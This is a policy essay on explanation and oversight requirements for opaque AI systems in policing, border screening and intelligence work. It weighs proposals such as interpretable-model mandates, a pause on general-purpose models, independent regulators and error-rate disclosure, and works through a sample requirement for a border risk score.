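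| | Translating intercepts | Ranking leads | Detaining a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a test can show | How often translators find errors | How many top leads prove serious | Little, if real cases are few |
| Who can catch a mistake | Anyone who knows the language | Investigators, but only for leads they follow up | The detainee, if she knows the reason |
| What refusal costs | Most messages go unread | Some serious leads come too late | Possibly an attack, if no other grounds exist |
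| Is reliability enough? | Usually | To set the order of work | No, except very briefly |

The reliability argument succeeds almost completely for translation. A translator can check a sample against the originals, and nobody complains about how the model chose its words. But good average accuracy is not enough when a single sentence becomes evidence, because a model could render "wedding" as "operation" and lead police to arrest the writer. A human translator should check every passage that supports an action against someone. This takes little work, because an agency may translate 10,000 messages and rely on 20.

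Ranking leads is harder to judge, because staff have to read some leads first and any order will put some serious ones too low. A system with a good record can reasonably set the order, provided that staff regularly read a sample of the lowest-ranked leads. However, that record does not establish anything about the person ranked highest. Investigators who follow up the lead should be able to say what they found, and if they found nothing, a high rank is no reason to keep watching that person.

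The case for requiring a plausible account that the person can contest is strongest for detention. The detainee loses her liberty at once, and only she may know the fact that would clear her. But this requirement also does the most harm here if a system has flagged a real attacker and the police have no other grounds to detain him. They can still watch or question him while they look for other grounds, and the weaker the system's record on similar cases, the less they risk by waiting.

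How long the detention lasts matters too. If an explosives scanner with a good test record goes off, guards may reasonably hold a passenger for the ten minutes it takes to search her bag. They can tell her why, and the search will show whether the scanner was wrong. If a model rates her as a likely terrorist, there is no similarly quick way to check, and holding her until the prediction proves false could mean holding her indefinitely.

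## Which explanation requirements have been proposed, and would they work?

A police force or border agency can meet most current duties without finding out why its system flagged someone. Several researchers, lawyers and campaigners want stricter rules. Some would ban opaque models from certain work, while others would allow them but require more evidence, oversight or disclosure.

### Use the interpretable model if it is as good

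In 2019 Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models were at the same task. A regulator could enforce either rule by refusing to approve a system without this comparison. An agency that wanted an opaque border score would have to build at least one interpretable model first.

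Deciding what counts as "equally well" is difficult. On tables of records, interpretable models usually come within about five percentage points of the best opaque ones. Suppose the agency tests one of each on 1,000 past crossings, and the opaque model gets 850 right and the interpretable one 845. That gap could easily be chance, but an agency that prefers the opaque model could present it as proof that the rule does not apply. The rule needs a margin, such as two percentage points, set before the test.

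An agency also cannot prove that no interpretable model would do as well, only that the ones it tried did worse. This is the best objection to the strict rule, because the easiest way to evade the rule is to make little effort to find an interpretable model that works. The weaker rule partly answers this objection, because an overseer who can see what the agency tried can ask a security-cleared outside team to search more thoroughly.

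Listing only the permitted types of model would not work either. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that a decision tree can be as uninformative as a neural network's weights. Suppose an agency wants to flag anyone whose shopping is worth more than they declared. A person can state that rule in one line, but a tree that tests one amount at a time has to approximate it with many smaller rules, about 100 if it covers amounts up to €1,000 in steps of €10. The law should therefore limit a model's size, as Rudin's own index-card test does, as well as its type.

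Her rule would have little effect on face matching or translation, where no interpretable model comes close.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

Relins and Birks make four recommendations for policing, each dependent on the ones before it. The first is that every policy on police AI should state which provisions apply to narrow systems and which to general-purpose models. For example, a duty to report an error rate makes sense for face matching, but not for a tool that will attempt any task an officer types in.

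A system would count as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, however narrow the product. The stricter rules would therefore cover an arrangement suggested earlier for FBI tips, in which a language model extracts the facts stated in each tip and a short points score ranks the tips.

That seems too broad. A tip either names a place or it doesn't, so a force can check 1,000 extractions by hand and publish the error rate, as it would for a narrow system. The force can repeat the test after each update, which would answer Relins and Birks if they objected that the result holds for only one version of the model.

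Relins and Birks also recommend that forces prefer a narrow tool wherever the data, methods and expertise to build one exist. A force that chose a general-purpose model would have to record why no narrow tool was viable. A purpose-built tool may cost a single force far more than a chatbot subscription. But forces share many tasks, so a national unit such as Police.AI, which the British government recently set up, could build one tool for every force. Narrow tools can still be bad, and Relins and Birks themselves cite the poor record of some in criminal justice.

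### A pause, and a body to end it

The most drastic recommendation is to pause operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have methods for evaluating them on particular police tasks and enough results to describe how they behave. Relins and Birks argue that this evaluation has to come before deployment. Hardly anyone will want to withdraw a tool after a force has paid for it, after staff have come to depend on it, and after ministers have announced the savings.

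They also doubt that general tests would work. In a 2025 study they cite, Bai and colleagues found that language models that passed direct tests for bias still associated race with crime and weapons on indirect tests.

A pause would leave messages untranslated and reports unread. It might also push officers towards public chatbots whose use nobody logs. Relins and Birks acknowledge that individual staff have driven adoption as much as official programmes have. Research could continue during a pause, though, because a force can run a model on closed cases without acting on its output.

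It is less clear how the pause could end. Relins and Birks argue that no agreed standard of success exists for most of what these models write, yet they call the evidence that would end the pause "a concrete and achievable standard". Both claims can be true only if evaluators test one task at a time, for example by checking whether a summary of an incident report leaves out an injury. But if a well-defined task makes a general-purpose model testable, their case for ignoring how narrow the product is becomes weaker.

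A national body independent of suppliers, police and government would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could refuse a system, attach conditions or suspend it. Each authorisation would cover one version of a model. If an evaluation took three months and the supplier replaced its model every two months, each version would be out of date before the body approved it. A police force could require the supplier by contract to keep the approved version running, but it would then be using an older model.

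Staffing the body would also be hard, since Relins and Birks say that the expertise to evaluate these models in operation does not yet exist. They want to concentrate the few suitable specialists in one place. Outsiders might then be unable to check the body's judgement, so Relins and Birks would require it to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in detail.

Others in Britain want a regulator with a wider remit. The Open Rights Group has called for a watchdog that could block AI systems and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them.

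The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This affects explanation requirements because a police force cannot explain a model whose supplier keeps its workings secret. If the duty to explain binds only the force, the force may be unable to comply.

### Remedies for secret systems

Deeks's proposals for national security agencies mainly concern who reviews an AI system and when. Within the executive branch, she proposed in Just Security that government lawyers advise early on whether to use machine learning at all and which data to avoid. Several agencies would also jointly review high-risk tools, in a process modelled on the one Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. In the aid worker's case, a lawyer could have kept religion and obvious proxies for it out of the training data, which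 is much easier than working out whether a finished network uses them.

In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book, Deeks argues that AI shifts power from lawyers to engineers. She writes that engineers build values into a system when they choose its initial weights and the outcomes it should favour. The initial weights are usually random, so the choice of outcomes matters far more. For instance, a model trained to predict whom analysts will choose to watch will learn the analysts' prejudices along with their skill.

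She therefore wants intelligence officers, ethicists and lawyers to work closely with the engineers. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked, and so misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI. According to Patel, the law would restrict such systems, require agencies to notify Congress of certain decisions, and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Congress would also get a joint committee on AI, with permanent staff who could build expertise. Deeks also hopes for pressure from allied governments, states and cities, because the agencies need their help.

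An AI system may produce no distinct events to report, so a law could instead require notices about the consequences of its use. For example, an agency might report each quarter how many people it had put under surveillance mainly because of a model's ranking, and how many of those cases it had since dropped.

Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, including how it tests its data and trains staff to resist automation bias. Patel is not optimistic, because such statements can be boilerplate. But she notes that Congress required the government to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and that the public learned a lot from those published about programmes that had long been secret. Agencies can probably say more about AI than people assume.

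Her own proposals include minimum staffing for internal oversight offices, a direct line from their staff to congressional committees, and published summaries of the agencies' AI inventories. The memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced had required those inventories, so Congress would now have to require them by law. These measures would not require anyone to explain the aid worker's ranking, but they would make an outsider more likely to know that the ranking existed and to ask what evidence supported it.

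### Banning some uses

Privacy International recommends that British law strengthen some existing safeguards and prohibit intelligence agencies from using AI in certain ways, especially to automate decisions. Parliament would have to pass the prohibitions, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner would be the obvious person to enforce them. Privacy International argues that AI gives agencies a reason to collect more personal data, and that they may move from investigating known threats to searching everyone's data for possible ones.

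A ban on certain uses of an opaque system is easier to enforce than a duty to explain its results, because an inspector only has to show that the agency used the system for a forbidden purpose and doesn't need to know why it produced a result.

The effect of a ban on automated decisions would depend, however, on how Parliament defined a decision. If it kept the current test for intelligence agencies, the ban would not affect the MI5 officer who never presses his reject button. The stricter police test would probably make his approvals illegal.

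Parliament could limit the ban to decisions about people, since agencies could fairly object that some decisions have to be automatic, such as blocking malicious software before it spreads through a government network. Agencies could also object that the ban would address a problem that doesn't exist, because Privacy International inferred many of their supposed uses of AI from other countries' practice. But if no agency lets a system decide whom to watch, the ban wouldn't require any of them to change what they do.

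### Disclosing errors first

Cofone and Strandburg would use the pattern of a system's errors to decide when its user must disclose more. They regard public bodies, and some companies, as agents of the public who may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. One of their examples is Amazon's CV-screening software, which systematically disadvantaged women.

One proposal would have an agency disclose error rates first, because they reveal little that would help smugglers or competitors. If the system wrongly flagged one group much more often than another, or produced far more false alarms than misses or the reverse, a court or regulator would presume that the agency owed further disclosure. The agency could rebut that presumption by justifying the pattern.

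The earlier system flagged about 10,000 of 10 million innocent travellers and missed ten of 100 threats. Nearly all its errors were false flags, but it was wrong about only 0.1% of innocent travellers and 10% of threats, so judged by rates it seems to err more towards missing threats. A disclosure rule has to specify whether to compare numbers of errors or error rates, or the agency will pick the comparison that suits it. An agency also seldom knows how many threats it missed, so comparing false flags between groups is the more practical trigger for disclosure.

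The usual objections to disclosure are that it helps people cheat the system and reveals trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure can differ by audience. For example, the public might get error rates and a description of the training data, while a judge sees the full design. They also don't count every change of behaviour in response to disclosure as cheating. A driver who learns that her record contains someone else's offence can have it corrected and avoid an unjustified search.

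Cofone and Strandburg also apply their framework to language models, but it would work less well there. Relins and Birks point out that a model may describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another group as "distressed". No error rate would show this, so an overseer would have to compare the model's descriptions.

### What no rule can demand

Any rule that requires explanations must also specify how accurate they need to be. Rao proves that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations.

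The proof applies the complexity gap theorem. If the law does not restrict capabilities, an agency may use a model so complex that any explanation a person can follow disagrees with it on at least one input. If the output is yes or no, the explanation gives the opposite answer for that input, so its worst-case error is not negligible.

If error means average disagreement, however, one wrong answer in a million might well be negligible. The earlier counting argument applies to average error only for models that behave almost at random. A particular border score may therefore have a short and nearly perfect explanation, but a legislator cannot promise one for every model that agencies might use.

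She has to give something up. She can limit agencies to models that are simple enough to explain, accept explanations that are sometimes wrong, or accept that people will not understand the model and rely on other evidence. In Rao's view, a workable requirement must state what kind of explanation is acceptable, how long it may be and how much error the law tolerates. If κ(δ) is the length of the shortest acceptable explanation with an error of at most δ, and k_max is the greatest length allowed, the requirement is feasible only when:

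κ(δ) ≤ k_max

If a law demands "full explainability" without specifying how much error an explanation may contain, it in effect allows none. Only an explanation as complex as the model itself is then sure to comply.

Rao's suggestion that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may already require the impossible is doubtful, because officers may be able to interpret an output from the system's record of past hits, without a simpler copy of the whole model.

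Nobody has a general method for computing κ, so a legislator cannot know in advance whether a requirement is feasible. An agency can show that the requirement is feasible by producing one explanation that is short enough and passes the test. If the agency fails to find one, the law can bar the system even if nobody knows whether such an explanation exists.

Rao would tolerate less error in riskier uses. This runs into a problem that Relins and Birks raise about rules for "high-stakes" AI. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor could rely on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. Because the same text may inform several decisions, the safest rule would set the error tolerance by the most serious decision staff are allowed to base on it.

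### Specifying the explanation

Rao also recommends separate requirements for separate purposes, because an auditor and a driver need to know different things. Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by source, depth and scope, which provides a vocabulary for writing these requirements.

| Dimension | Choice | Example for a flagged driver |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The process that made the decision | The rule in the points score that put her over the threshold |
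| | A second method that observes it | An estimate from a program that tested altered copies of her case |
| Depth | Which facts mattered | "Your earlier offence counted" |
| | How the model used them | "An earlier offence flags anyone who arrives after midnight" |
| | How training led to that use | "Officers often found goods on such drivers in the past" |
| Scope | One decision | Why the system flagged her |
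| | General behaviour | What usually distinguishes flagged drivers from others |

The depth of an explanation matters most after a mistake. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A picture that highlights the shell shows which part of the image mattered. An explanation of how training led the system to react to shells may also suggest where it will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

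The right source for an explanation depends on its use. For a service robot that surprises its owner, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation may be better than the true one. For investigations and legal compliance, they want the true explanation, taken from the process that made the decision. A border agency should have to meet that standard, because a driver who is given a plausible but false reason can't contest the real one.

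The scheme's definitions are better to borrow than its passage on compliance, which swaps the words "depth" and "scope". The scheme also leaves gaps. Sheh and Monteath accept that a printout of every weight in a network would be useless, even though it comes from the process that made the decision. They left the measurement of explanations to future work, so a legislator has to specify who receives the explanation, how it is tested, how much error is tolerated and what the penalty is.

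### A requirement for a border score

Suppose a tool like the Canadian compliance score flags 1% of drivers. A legislator could require one explanation for a flagged driver and another for an independent inspector.

| | For the driver | For the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Any driver whom an officer examines after seeing her score, within 30 days of her request | The inspector, every quarter and after each change to the model |
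| Source | Reruns of the model itself | A simplified copy of the model |
| Depth | How the model used the facts | How the model uses facts |
| Scope | One decision | General behaviour |
| Content | Up to three recorded facts that would have cleared her if they had been different | One page of rules that imitates the system |
| Fidelity test | The inspector reruns 400 randomly chosen cases with the stated facts changed | The inspector compares the page with the system on 100,000 recent crossings |
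| Tolerated error | The flag remains in at most three of the 400 cases | The page misses at most 50 of the 1,000 flagged drivers and wrongly flags at most 50 others |
| If the agency fails | Officers may not see scores until it passes a new test | It must switch to a simpler model or publicly ask the legislature for a higher tolerance |

If 2% of the drivers' explanations were wrong, a random sample of 400 would contain three or fewer wrong ones only about 4% of the time, so an agency that passes has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong.

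The inspector's page needs two limits because there are so many unflagged drivers. If the law allowed errors on 1% of them, the page could wrongly flag 990 drivers, about as many as the system flags in total.

For some flagged drivers, the system's decision will be impossible to explain in three facts or fewer, perhaps because a dozen small things added up. The law could require officers to have their own reason for searching these drivers. If six in every 100 flagged drivers were in this group, the agency could not rely on those six flags to justify a search. Accepting that loss is one way out of Rao's trilemma.

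A smuggling gang could send 50 clean cars across the border, request an explanation for each one the officers examined, and learn what the system looks for. To prevent this, the explanation given to a driver could contain only facts from her own record, such as an earlier offence, which she may be able to correct. The inspector would see the rest, including routes and times.

If the one-page imitation passes, the legislator should ask why the agency doesn't use it instead of the system. If the imitation also did as well as the system in a trial on randomly chosen shifts, Rudin's rule would require the agency to use the imitation.

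### Complying while explaining nothing

An agency could meet every line of this requirement without explaining anything. Suppose it buys a second opaque model that rates each journey's "route risk" from 0 to 10, and records the rating as a fact about the driver. The agency then tells a flagged driver, "Your route risk was 7. At 3, the system would not have flagged you." The explanation arrives within 30 days and contains a single fact, and the flag disappears every time the system is rerun with a rating of 3.

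The inspector's page might contain only the rule "flag anyone whose route risk is above 6" and match the system's decisions almost perfectly. The agency would pass both tests, but neither the driver nor the inspector would learn why officers had stopped her.

The legislator could close this gap by counting only facts that a person can check without a model, such as the date of an offence or the hour of a crossing. But the agency could still choose the most convenient of several true explanations. Suppose the system would have cleared the driver if she had arrived at noon, but also if she had held a different passport. An explanation that mentions only the time would pass the test. To catch this, the inspector would have to change the nationality in all 400 sampled cases, whatever the explanations mention.

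An explanation could be complete and easy to check and still give no reason for a search. Suppose the system flagged the driver because she crossed on a Tuesday, and would have cleared her on a Wednesday. She can confirm the day, but neither she nor the officer can see what it has to do with smuggling.

A requirement for deeper explanations would make the agency show which past searches led the model to treat Tuesdays as suspicious. The records might show that smugglers used to meet a weekly ferry, or that the most experienced search team always worked on Tuesdays. Rerunning the model cannot distinguish these explanations, so the inspector would have to read the records and decide whether they justify stopping anyone.
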